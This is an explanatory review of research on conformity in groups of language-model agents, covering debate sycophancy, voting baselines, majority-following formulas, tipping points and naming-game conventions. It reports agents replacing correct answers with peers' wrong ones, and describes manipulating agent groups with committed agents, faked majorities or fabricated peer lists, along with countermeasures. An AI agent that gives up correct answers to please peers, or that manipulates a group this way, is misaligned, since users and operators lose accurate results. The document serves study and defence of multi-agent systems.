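- In teams of two Qwen agents and one Llama, the best combination paired a peacemaker with troublemakers.

The largest gap between the best and worst mixes was 5.9 points, for a Qwen model and a Llama model on MMLU-Pro. Most of the worst mixes were very agreeable, and their disagreements collapsed more often.

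The paper recommends mixing the two temperaments, but its evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that a team should not consist entirely of peacemakers. CommonsenseQA's validation set has about 1,200 questions, so each accuracy score has a sampling error of roughly one point, and the best of dozens of combinations will slightly beat the baseline even if the prompts have no effect.

Varying the judge's agreeableness hardly changed the results, whether Qwen or Llama was the judge. This may be because the judge had to choose one of the debaters' answers, and an instruction to please the debaters doesn't help it choose when they disagree. Debaters also became more sycophantic in later rounds, so the paper suggests stopping after two or three.

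*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* traces this behaviour to training that rewards agreement with human feedback. But Kumarappan and Mujoo, in *Not Just RLHF*, found that base models from four families, which had not yet had that training, replaced right answers with their peers' wrong ones in the same pattern as the finished assistants. The later training partly reduced the problem. These results fit the earlier evidence that conformity to a group comes mostly from the text models first learn from.

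### Who listens to whom

When every agent in a debate reads all the others, one early mistake can reach the whole group at once. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, compared such groups with more sparsely connected and more centralised ones. Seven agents judged whether 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes were true or false, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B, which are all old models now.

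In the centralised arrangements, agents reported upward once, either directly to a hub or through two intermediaries, and the agent at the top decided. In the distributed arrangements, each agent exchanged views with two to six neighbours until all seven agents agreed or ten rounds had passed.

Each agent gave a verdict y (1 for false, 0 for true), a confidence p between 0 and 1, and a short justification. A formula then combined the agent's verdict with its neighbours':

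score = [α × p × y + (1 − α) × sum of neighbours' p × y] / [α × p + (1 − α) × sum of neighbours' p]

A score of at least 0.5 meant "false". The number α sets how much weight an agent's own view gets, from 0 (only its neighbours' views count) to 1 (only its own view counts).

The best setting was usually 0.75. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy for three arrangements. A single GPT-4o scored 70%.

| Arrangement | α = 0 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
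|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents report to a hub | 69% | 82% | 77% |
| Ring, two neighbours each | 70% | 79% | 78% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 74% | 85% | 80% |

With α at 0.75, the fully connected group agreed after 3.4 rounds on average and the ring after 5.1. Groups with more connections agreed faster and were somewhat more accurate, but they also settled on a wrong verdict with high confidence more often, especially when agents gave their own views little weight.

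These results do not establish 0.75 as the right amount of stubbornness for an agent. The formula applied the weight, and the agents did not choose it. They also read their neighbours' reports before answering, so even at α = 1 they were not independent. The effect of α also depends on the network. If all confidences are equal, an α of 0.75 makes an agent's own vote worth three of its neighbours' votes. Its two neighbours in a ring can then never outvote it, but five of its six neighbours in the full group can. Han and colleagues report only that the standard errors are below 0.09, so the errors could be larger than most of the differences in the table.

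The centralised groups depended heavily on the hub. When a GPT-3.5 hub received reports from a branch of GPT-3.5 agents and a branch of GPT-4o agents, it agreed with 81% of the GPT-3.5 branch and 69% of the GPT-4o branch, although the GPT-4o branch was more accurate. Han and colleagues call this a bias toward the same model. It could equally have happened because a GPT-3.5 hub would reach many of the same verdicts as other GPT-3.5 agents without reading their reports.

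### Debate against a plain vote

Debate uses many more model calls than a single answer does, so a fair comparison gives the single model several attempts too. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies of debate and other multi-agent systems. The systems were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than baselines that used repeated sampling or a matched budget. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a system had beaten a single answer, the advantage disappeared against these baselines.

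In one of the audited studies, by Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues (2025), debate appeared to help when compared with a single answer, but it was less accurate than a vote among the same agents before they debated. Averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and the vote before the debate 74.7%.

Choi and colleagues also proposed a mathematical reason, which *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops further. In the model, an agent keeps a count for each possible answer and adds one whenever it hears that answer from anyone. If identical agents all lean 70% toward the right answer, then on average 70% of what they hear is right, so updating their counts leaves the average lean at 70%, though a particular debate can drift either way. The model leaves out the content of the arguments,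 which debate is supposed to exploit. Real debates often do no better than the model predicts, which suggests that agents make little use of that content.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found much the same with 23 small models. Three agents debating for three rounds beat one agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three tests. Voting over nine independent answers matched debate on two of these tests and beat it by 2.3 points on the third, while debate used 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). But *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate did slightly better than voting on average.

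Debate can also remove disagreement that helps identify errors, while barely changing accuracy. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven companies judge whether computer programs were correct. The models were unanimous on 39.5% of the programs before discussion and 95.2% after one round, but accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. At least one model had initially dissented from two-thirds of the panel's wrong decisions, but by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous.

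Of the changed verdicts, 96.3% moved toward the majority, which suggests conformity, but asking the judges to reconsider without showing them their peers' responses was enough to produce 79.6% of the rise in unanimity. Showing them their peers' verdicts without the reasons produced 91.5% of it. Judges changed about as many verdicts in every condition, and when Shu showed them random verdicts, most of the changes followed those. Reconsidering seems to make judges more willing to change a verdict, and the verdicts they see then influence the direction of the change, with the arguments adding little. These figures describe the easier programs. More than half of the original 600 dropped out because a judge's reply was unreadable, and a disproportionate share of those were contested.

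### When yielding helps

An agent has to be able to change its answer to benefit from a peer who is right. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) studied debates among three copies of the same model. In 6,525 debates on MMLU-Pro, nearly all using one of three small open models, the group lost a correct majority 251 times and corrected a wrong one 804 times, which raised accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points.

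This seems to contradict the studies in which debate adds nothing to a vote. One difference is the baseline, since three first answers often include no majority, and even a poor discussion can break a tie. A follow-up supports this explanation. When a tied vote counted as wrong, agents that reconsidered privately scored 1.4 to 4.8 points below agents that debated. When Li and colleagues gave ties the credit that a random choice would earn, the agents that reconsidered privately scored between 1.6 points worse and 0.4 points better than those that debated.

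Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, reached a similar result with five GPT-4o agents. On questions where the agents disagreed, 37% of answers changed when an agent reconsidered alone. Of the answers that did not change, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer after the agent saw its peers' choices. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Over all 4,900 questions, the group's vote was right 77.35% of the time both after private reconsideration and after a full exchange of reasoning, but the exchange used 57% more tokens.

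Whether a correct peer prevails depends mostly on how many other peers are also correct. Hao and colleagues constructed sets of four peers and varied how many were correct.

| Correct peers out of four | Agent's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

When only one agent is correct, it rarely persuades the others, though debate could help most in this case because a vote would have given the wrong answer. In the actual debates, among agents that were wrong and had kept their answer when reconsidering alone, about half had no correct peer to learn from, and only 11% faced a correct majority.

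Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple formula for when another round helps. Let a be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in a round, and b the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. The round lowers average accuracy if accuracy already exceeds

a / (a + b)

The same arithmetic works for a group's majority answer. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, three copies of the model GLM-4.6 started with correct majorities on 152 of 200 questions. Debate corrected 5 of the 48 wrong majorities (a = 0.104) and overturned 6 of the 152 correct ones (b = 0.039), so the threshold was about 73%. The group started above it, at 76%, and ended at 75.5%. Debate therefore helps more on hard questions, where the group's starting accuracy is low. The formula treats a and b as fixed, but Hao's table shows that they depend strongly on how many peers are right.

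How often a model changes its answer matters less than whether those changes correct errors or introduce them. In Li's debates, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, but the Llama groups lost 8.5% of their correct majorities, while the Sonnet groups lost 2.2%.

### Remedies for debating teams

The most direct protection is to keep the first majority answer and ignore the later debate. Li and colleagues tested this by replaying their debates with the first majority as the final answer, which would have prevented all 251 losses but also all 804 corrections. A more selective rule went back to the first majority only if the majority changed in round one. In a separate set of debates where losses were unusually common, this rule prevented 74 losses and 56 corrections.

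Recording the first answers without enforcing them takes almost no extra work, and an operator can use the initial disagreements to decide where to check. Shu recommends checking before agents see one another's verdicts or even take a second look. In that experiment, replacing one judge's vote with the result of running part of the program's tests corrected the panel in 8 of 2,037 trials before the debate and in none afterwards, because one vote can change a seven-member decision only when the split is four to three.

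The evidence for assigning agents to dissent is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. The troublemaker prompts only instruct an agent to be honest when it disagrees. The experiments don't test a true devil's advocate, which would argue against the majority regardless of its own beliefs. Mixing models looks more promising than mixing temperaments, because in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* mixed-model teams overturned 63.7% of initial majorities that were wrong, compared with 42.9% for same-model teams.

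Sharing confidence scores could help a lone correct agent, provided that confident agents are right more often. Models tend to be overconfident, so *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* trained small models to state their confidence accurately on a scale from 0 to 10 and to use other agents' scores. It also sampled ten first answers and started the debate with the five most varied ones. With both changes, Qwen2.5 7B scored 36.1% on a set of hard science questions, against 33.9% in ordinary debate and 33.5% by voting. On school mathematics, the corresponding scores were 93.2%, 84.7% and 90.8%. A version trained without confidence scores, but with the same varied start, reached 35.3% on the science questions, so some of the gain there came from the extra training and sampling.

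Another approach is to warn agents about their peers. Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Too Polite to Disagree*, had six small models discuss a user's claim and gave each one a ranking of how sycophantic its peers had been in earlier tests. The majority's accuracy rose by 10.5 percentage points. The method is practical because producing the rankings doesn't require knowing the right answers. But a fair test would also include users who are right. The user in these discussions was always wrong, so anything that made agents contradict the user more often would have raised accuracy.

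*CONCAT* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups agents by answer and lets only the most confident member of each group take part in the exchange, which roughly halved debate time with two of the models tested. Ma, Zhang and colleagues designed the method to save computation, but it also keeps agents from simply following the majority, because each agent hears from only one agent per answer. The study did not measure whether this makes a lone correct agent more persuasive.

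## Groups choosing between two opinions

In a debate with a right answer, following the majority can be sensible because the majority is often right. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, removed that reason by having groups of agents choose between two meaningless letters, so an agent had no information except the others' choices. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority following beyond human scale*. A follow-up in May 2026 replaced the letters with mostly political opinions and tested whether a group can get stuck on the side its members lean against.

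### One agent at a time

Each run with the letters starts with half the agents supporting k and half supporting z. The program picks one agent at random and shows it a list of the other agents, each with a random name such as "X7v" and the letter it supports. The prompt asks the agent to reply with only the opinion it wants to support. The program records the reply as the agent's new letter and picks another agent.

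The prompt contains no instruction to agree, and the agents get no reward for agreeing. They have no memory of earlier turns, and the list leaves out the chosen agent's own letter, so the agent doesn't know its earlier view and can't defend it.

Models can be slightly biased toward one label even when both labels are meaningless, so the program swaps the two letters at random between turns. This works for k and z but not for "yes" and "no", because the models' bias toward "yes" is too strong.

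When 50 agents took about ten turns each, groups built on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while groups built on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B groups moved toward agreement but didn't reach it in the time allowed. In another simulation, 150 Llama agents had to split into two groups whenever they failed to agree. They kept splitting until the groups were small enough to agree. One group of 25 agreed quickly.

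All ten models date from 2024 or earlier and are several generations old. The method still applies to new models, but the figures for these ten may not.

### A rule with two numbers

To describe a group, De Marzo and colleagues use its collective opinion

m = (N_A − N_B) / N

where N_A agents support option A, N_B support option B, and N is the total. If 35 of 50 agents support A and 15 support B, m is 0.4. An even split gives 0, and unanimity gives +1 or −1.

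They then measured how often an agent picks A at each value of m. In the more general form from the follow-up study, the curve that fits is

P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

P(m) is the probability that the agent picks A. The function tanh (the hyperbolic tangent) is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1, and the rest of the formula converts its value to a probability between 0 and 1. The majority force β sets how strongly the majority influences the agent's choice. At β = 0 the agent picks either opinion with equal probability, and at a very high β it always picks the majority opinion.

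The bias h is the agent's lean toward A, or toward B if h is negative. It is measured on the same scale as m, so an agent with h = 0.1 is undecided when m is −0.1, which means that 55% of the group supports B. An agent with h = 0.4 is undecided when 70% of the group supports B. In the experiment with letters, the swapping removes the bias, so h is zero.

The table shows how often an unbiased agent picks A.

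| Majority force | 60% of the group supports A | 80% of the group supports A |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 55% | 65% |
| β = 1 | 60% | 77% |
| β = 2 | 69% | 92% |
| β = 4 | 83% | 99% |

At β = 1, an agent that sees a small majority for A picks A about as often as the group already does, so the majority doesn't grow. Above 1, the agent picks A more often than that, so each turn tends to enlarge the majority, which makes the next agent even more likely to join it. Below 1, majorities shrink back toward an even split. β = 1 is therefore the threshold at which an unbiased group starts to form a lasting majority.

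Physicists use the same formula in a model of magnets where the average direction of all the atoms pulls on each one. De Marzo told Dolan that the surprise was how uniformly the language models followed it. The match is less remarkable than it sounds, because the formula is another way of writing the logistic curve, which statisticians routinely fit to choices between two options. A language model also uses this curve to convert the gap between two options' scores into probabilities. If each additional supporter of A widens the gap by the same amount, the model's choices will follow the formula. So the formula is a good summary of how these models respond to a majority, but it doesn't explain why they respond that way. One of the ten models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, didn't fit the formula and went slightly against small majorities.

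### How large a group can agree

A majority force above 1 produces a majority, but not necessarily unanimity. With β = 1.5, an unbiased group settles at about m = 0.86, so 7% of its agents are on the other side at any moment. For larger values of β, the expected number of dissenters is roughly

N × e^(−2β)

The group can easily reach full agreement once this number is about one or less, which requires β to be at least half the natural logarithm of N, or about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. At lower values of β, unanimity requires an unlikely run of chance choices, and the expected wait grows exponentially with group size.

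Larger groups need a stronger majority force to reach agreement, but the measured majority force of most models fell as groups grew. The largest group that can be expected to agree is the size at which the measured force just meets the required force. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had enough majority force at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. Across the models, the limit rose steeply with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

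These limits apply only to unanimity. A group of 1,000 agents with β = 2 would have about 20 dissenters and count as uncoordinated, even though 98% of its agents agreed. That level of agreement would be enough for many purposes, such as settling on a common file format.

To test whether the models lose count in long lists, De Marzo and colleagues asked them for the most frequent letter in a sequence, with no mention of friends or opinions. Even the models that failed to follow majorities did well. With 501 letters and a fairly close split, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%, and accuracy didn't generally decline as sequences got longer. Poor counting therefore doesn't explain why the majority force fell as groups grew. It could still weaken the response to narrow majorities, since several models misjudged more than a fifth of the close splits.

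The follow-up study did not find the same decline in newer models. The majority force of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, while the bias tended to shrink. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, suggest that a longer list of peers weakens the effect of the agent's own bias. The models, the prompt and the options had all changed since the first study, so it is unclear which change removed the decline. But there is now little reason to expect a group to split just because it is large.

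AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release about the first study, describes AI as having a larger "Dunbar number" than people. That number is Robin Dunbar's estimate of how many personal relationships someone can maintain, about 150 to 200. The agents had no relationships to maintain and worked only from a list of letters. A thousand people who could all see a running tally might also settle quickly on one of two letters. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the experiment tested none of the abilities that real cooperation needs, such as dividing work or resisting a majority that is wrong.

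### Stuck on the side its members lean against

The follow-up study applied the same procedure to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, such as "gun control" and "gun rights". Six pairs were trivial, such as "cats" and "dogs". Each group had 50 agents, all built on the same model. In the main example, Gemma 3 27B agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". The experimenters ran the group 25 times from each of seven starting points.

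From an even split, the group always moved to gender self-identification. When 70% of the agents started on the side of biological sex classification (m = −0.4), some runs moved back toward self-identification and others moved further away. When 90% started there (m = −0.8), nearly every run ended close to full agreement on biological sex classification. The study calls this result collective misalignment, meaning that the group stably holds the position opposite to the one its members lean toward.

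Groups did not always get stuck. The same model returned to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels" from every starting point, and Llama 3.1 8B returned to gender self-identification on the pair where Gemma got stuck.

The rule predicts which groups can get stuck. A group comes to rest when the proportion of agents picking A equals the proportion that already supports it, or in symbols

m = tanh(β(m + h))

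If the bias is weak and the majority force is above 1, this equation has three solutions. Two are resting points, one on each side. The third is a dividing point between them, and the group moves away from it in one direction or the other. As the bias toward A grows, the resting point on B's side and the dividing point move closer together until they merge and disappear. After that, the group returns to A from any start. A group can therefore stay stuck only if β is above 1 and

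|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × arctanh √(1 − 1/β)

where arctanh reverses tanh. With β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its arctanh is 0.881, so the boundary is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27.

The table compares two groups with β = 2 that both start at m = −0.9, with 95% of their agents supporting B. One has a bias of 0.1 toward A, below the boundary, and the other has a bias of 0.4, above it. For simplicity, the table assumes that all agents choose at once in each round and that each group matches the average prediction exactly.

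| Round | Bias of 0.1 | Bias of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 1 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| 2 | −0.93 | −0.62 |
| 3 | −0.93 | −0.41 |
| 4 | −0.93 | −0.02 |
| 5 | −0.93 | 0.64 |
| 6 | −0.93 | 0.97 |
| 7 | −0.93 | 0.99 |

In the first round, only 5% of the more biased group supports A, but an agent there picks A 12% of the time, so support for A grows. In the less biased group, an agent picks A only 4% of the time, and A's already small support shrinks.

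The less biased group's dividing point is about −0.20. For the group to escape from −0.93, about 18 of 50 agents would have to switch to A by chance before others switched back. This is so unlikely that the group could stay stuck for a very long time, although in theory it would eventually escape.

If the same group started from an even split, it would usually end up at +0.97. Almost 99% of the agents would then support A, even though each agent picks A only 60% of the time when it sees an even split. Conformity therefore turns a slight individual lean into near unanimity, whichever side wins. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) reports this kind of amplification in more practical tasks. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents that built stock portfolios together quickly converged on American stocks when the models' sampling temperature (the randomness of their output)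 was low, and their returns were worse. The more likely danger for a group that starts without a majority is that it will amplify its own lean.

### How many opinions can trap a group

De Marzo and colleagues fitted β and h for each model and opinion pair to find which pairs fell inside the boundary. More than 60% did for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini (the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning turned off) and about 30% for ChatGPT (GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning). The last two are well behind their companies' best models in late 2026.

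They also tested the prediction directly by taking 20 random pairs for each model and running ten simulations of each pair, starting from 0.9 on the disfavoured side. The boundary correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed stuck from those on which they recovered. This is good evidence that the rule describes the groups well, because the fits came from individual choices and the test followed whole groups over time.

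The percentages themselves are less informative because they depend on which pairs the researchers included. The list contains three versions of the gun ownership dispute, three of the abortion dispute, and two nearly identical pairs on the right to die. Five versions of the prompt's introductory text all produced the same S-shaped curve, but the fitted numbers changed enough that a pair could trap a group with one wording and not with another.

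In three model families, the larger model usually had the stronger majority force, although the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5. De Marzo and colleagues therefore expect more capable models to be more vulnerable. But when Soffer and colleagues had models reason step by step about questions with right answers, larger models conformed less. The results may differ because more capable models are better at working out right answers, but respond more to the list of peers' opinions when a question has no right answer.

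### Committed agents and group memory

A group that starts evenly split usually settles on the option it is biased toward, so getting it to choose the other option takes some intervention. De Marzo and colleagues used committed agents, which support one option whatever the others choose. Ordinary agents see these agents in the same list as everyone else and can't tell them apart.

Thirty-five agents committed to biological sex classification were enough to move 50 ordinary Gemma agents to that position, and the ordinary agents kept it after the committed agents left. For the energy pair, the group returned to renewable energy once the committed agents left, even when there had been 225 of them.

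The rule also gives the tipping point, the number of committed agents at which a group abruptly changes sides. Ordinary agents in the formula now respond to the average of everyone in the list, including the committed agents. The group of 50 from the earlier example, with β = 2 and a bias of 0.1 toward A, is resting near +0.97.

- Moving it to B takes slightly more than 14 committed agents, so in theory 14 fail and 15 succeed. These are about 22% of everyone present.
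- Moving it back to A takes between five and six, so six are enough.

In practice, chance makes the first number less exact. With 14 committed agents, the ordinary agents fluctuate around m = 0.67, and three or four chance switches would take them past the dividing point. An observer would have little warning, since about four in five of the ordinary agents still support A just before the group tips.

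After the committed agents leave, the group's opinion depends on its history. Two groups with the same model, bias and number of agents can hold opposite opinions because one of them once included 15 committed agents. The remaining agents don't remember them, but their effect persists through the list of current opinions, which each agent reads before choosing and then updates with its choice.

To measure this effect, the experimenters started with 30 agents committed to one side, gradually replaced them with 30 committed to the other, and then reversed the process. The group changed sides at different points in each direction, as the rule predicts. However, the experimenters allowed only about one turn per ordinary agent before measuring at each stage, and a group that was slow to respond would also have changed sides late in both directions. The group that kept its opinion after its 35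 temporary agents had left is therefore stronger evidence of memory.

De Marzo and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit tipping points, in some cases with fewer committed agents than 10% of the number of ordinary ones. So few agents probably can't tip the groups that conform most. For an unbiased group, the formula gives a tipping point of about 10% at a majority force of β = 1.5, 19% at β = 2 and 32% at β = 3. A stronger majority force makes it possible to trap a group on more issues, but also makes the group harder to move. Moving a group against its bias takes even more committed agents, so a small number can do it only if the group conforms weakly and had almost no preference to begin with.

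The same calculation gives the number of agents needed to reverse an attack, which is smaller than the number needed to carry it out because the bias favors the reversal. In the example, six honest agents that never change their answers could reverse the effect of 15 attackers, provided that the attackers have left and someone notices the problem.

The agents respond to the opinions they see, so an attacker might be able to fake a majority with a few accounts that post constantly. An attacker could also show a single agent a fabricated list of peers, as in the Asch-style experiments. The operator of a group can make both attacks harder by counting each verified agent once and controlling who writes the list.

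### Whether this is misalignment

In AI safety, a misaligned system is usually one that acts against the intentions or values of the people it is supposed to serve. The study uses the word for a group that disagrees with its members' own lean. The two meanings coincide only if that lean is right. For "city life" against "country life", neither side is misaligned in any ordinary sense. On most of the political pairs, people disagree about which answer an aligned model should give, or whether it should take a side at all. If a model leans toward looser gun laws and its group ends up supporting stricter ones, some people would call that an improvement. (Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, also use the term, in a study where interaction can magnify, create or overturn biases depending on the size of the group.)

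With β = 2, the boundary implies that a group can get stuck only if its agents pick their preferred option less than 74% of the time when the others are evenly split. The formula predicts recovery for the strongest preferences, as happened with renewable energy. If safety training gives a model an equally strong aversion to, say, helping with a bioweapon, the formula suggests that a group of its agents would recover too. The study doesn't test such requests. They would be worth testing because a higher majority force lets a group override a stronger preference, and at β = 3 the limit rises from 74% to about 93%.

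The study describes its agents as individually aligned, but infers their bias from answers they gave when shown a list of peers. It reports no comparison with agents that answered alone. The fitted bias tended to shrink as the list grew, so it can't simply be the opinion an agent would give alone.

The answer format probably increases conformity too. Agents reply with only a short label, and the experimenters turned off reasoning or kept it minimal. Reasoning reduced conformity on questions with a right answer, but it might reduce it less here, because a model reasoning about whether to choose k or z could sensibly decide to join the majority. On a political question, it might recall arguments for its own view or decline to choose. De Marzo told Dolan that goals or rewards would probably make coordination easier. That seems right if the agents share the same goals, but conflicting goals seem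 more likely to make coordination harder.

Finally, every agent sees every other agent. Large groups rarely work this way, since people and programs mostly deal with a few contacts. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), Itkin replaces each agent with a simple formula fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand model replies, and simulates a large society on a laptop. Itkin shows that the error from treating the agents as one average agent shrinks as the group grows if they all respond to the same overall figure. If each responds only to its neighbours, the error may not shrink, and clusters with different opinions can matter. The tipping points above may therefore be wrong for a sparse network. Where the committed agents are placed could also matter, and *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) varies this in experiments where agents agree on a name.

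De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested three small models on a grid where each agent saw only its four neighbours and chose "yes" or "no". The groups often agreed, mainly because every agent preferred the same word, which De Nobili calls "consensus by shared preference". For Llama 3.1 8B, the model most influenced by neighbours, De Nobili reports that the bias towards the preferred word was about eight times as strong as the influence of a single neighbour at the lowest temperature. The bias was therefore about twice as strong as the combined influence of four neighbours who agreed. At that strength, an agent would still pick its preferred word about 94% of the time when all four neighbours chose the other.

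The grid experiment shows that fitting both numbers can reveal when agreement comes from similarity rather than influence. It doesn't establish that agents with few neighbours are generally independent, because the models' strong preference for the word "yes" explains part of the result.

The fitted numbers also vary with the task. In small debates about whether to assign a job to Jane or John, Okawa found a negative conformity value for versions of GPT-4.1, meaning they tended to move away from the others' choices. DeepSeek V3 had the strongest positive value. Okawa also found that higher sampling temperatures weakened agreement, whereas De Marzo and colleagues saw little change over a narrower range of temperatures. To predict how a group will behave, it is therefore safer to measure its majority force and bias with the actual model, prompt and question.

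Mixing models can weaken conformity. In Okawa's experiments, groups with one agent each from GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek reached a weaker consensus than groups of three identical agents. This benefit is limited because most models tended to lean the same way in the study of 100 opinion pairs.

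## Groups agreeing on a name

Agents often know nothing about the group as a whole and remember only their last few partners. The naming game tests whether such agents can still agree on a name. Luc Steels introduced it in 1995 to study how a vocabulary could arise without anyone deciding on it. Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli later had groups of people play it. Groups in which anyone could meet anyone came to share one name, while groups in which people met only fixed neighbours stayed split between several.

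Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had language models play the game. In each meeting, the program draws two agents at random, and each picks a letter from a fixed list without seeing the other's pick. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt shows its last five meetings, including both picks and the points. The prompt describes a 100-round game with a single "Player 2" and sets the goal of collecting as many points as possible. It doesn't mention a group, so the agent can't know that its partner keeps changing.

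### Six meetings among four agents

Suppose four agents play with two names, Q and M. For simplicity, assume each agent picks the name its partners have used most often, or the one used most recently if there is a tie. The first picks are random.

| Meeting | Agents | Picks | What they will pick next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | Q and M | Agent 1: M, agent 2: Q |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | M and M | Both M |
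| 3 | 1 and 3 | M and M | Both M |
| 4 | 2 and 4 | Q and M | Agent 2: M, agent 4: Q |
| 5 | 1 and 4 | M and Q | Both M |
| 6 | 2 and 3 | M and M | Both M |

After every pair has met once, all four agents pick M, though none of them counted the group's choices. Three of the four started with M. Agent 4 switched to Q in meeting 4 but switched back in its next meeting. If agents 3 and 4 had both started with Q, everyone would have ended on Q after the same six meetings.

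Real models behave similarly. After its first meeting, a Llama 3.1 70B agent kept its name 99.4% of the time if the names had matched, and switched to its partner's name 97.3% of the time if they hadn't.

### How quickly groups agree

Ashery and colleagues tested groups of 24 agents choosing from ten letters, using four models that are now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, 3 and 3.1. Groups built on every model came to share one letter, and all but the Llama 2 groups did so within 15 rounds. If a round has as many meetings as there are agents, as in the team's later work, 15 rounds would be about 30 meetings per agent. Llama 3 groups of 200 agents also agreed, in a similar number of rounds, and so did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

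Agreement is common in other models too, but not universal. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a similar game with 12 open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters. Ten agreed on a name in at least 90% of runs, while Qwen1.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B never agreed. Small changes to the prompt could reverse these results. Phi-3 mini never agreed when the prompt described the agent's personality in a table instead of a sentence, and Llama 3.1 8B always agreed when the prompt gave its agents a self-interested personality.

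Some of this agreement came from agents already favouring similar names before they interacted. Bin Tareaf's agents at first all read the ten names in the same order and tended to favour the same ones. When each agent read the names in its own random order, groups using seven of the eight models still agreed in every run, but they took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the names from the start.

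### A preference that first picks don't show

Some letters won far more often than others, even though every letter earned the same reward. Sometimes this was because agents favored one letter from the start. For example, Llama 3 agents that could choose any letter of the alphabet mostly started with A, and their groups settled on A.

But groups also showed preferences when individual agents seemed to have none. When the only names available were Q and M, each model's first picks were split too evenly to reveal a preference, even over 5,000 to 10,000 trials. Yet the groups settled on M in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1 and 36 of 40 with Llama 2. Claude groups did so in 26 of 40 runs, which is much weaker evidence because a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

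The preference for M comes from how a model responds to its first few meetings. The table shows how often a Llama 3.1 agent switched to the name its partner had chosen after a mismatch in its second meeting.

| First two meetings | Switches from Q to M | Switches from M to Q |
|---|---|---|
| A match, then a mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Two mismatches | 84.8% | 45.1% |

After a mismatch, Llama 3.1 agents are more likely to switch from Q to M than from M to Q, so a mismatch tends to increase the number of agents using M. If both agents always switched, they would exchange names and the number using each name would stay the same. By the third pick, M's share is about 56%. Agents then meet M more often, which makes matches on M more common and increases its lead.

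The individual model's preference appears only once it has something in memory, so a bias test that asks each agent one question in a fresh conversation would miss it. The effect can occur without assistant training. The base version of Llama 3.1 showed no preference between two random strings on its first pick, but chose one of them 63% of the time on its second.

### Overturning a settled name

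Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a group holds its name by filling every agent's memory with matches on one letter, then making some agents always choose the other letter. The supplement to *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* gives the smallest number of these committed agents that converted the rest of the group.

| Model | Agents in total | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
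|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The name that groups prefer is harder to replace. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. Similarly, in the experiments with a full tally, groups with a strong enough bias recovered by themselves. Claude's equal numbers are consistent with the evidence being weak that its groups prefer M.

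In similar experiments with people, the tipping point was between 21% and 25% of the group. Claude's 21% may match this only by coincidence, given the results for other models. Bin Tareaf tested nine models with committed shares of up to 40%. Two changed names at 20%, two at 30% and three at 40%, while Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B kept their original name throughout.

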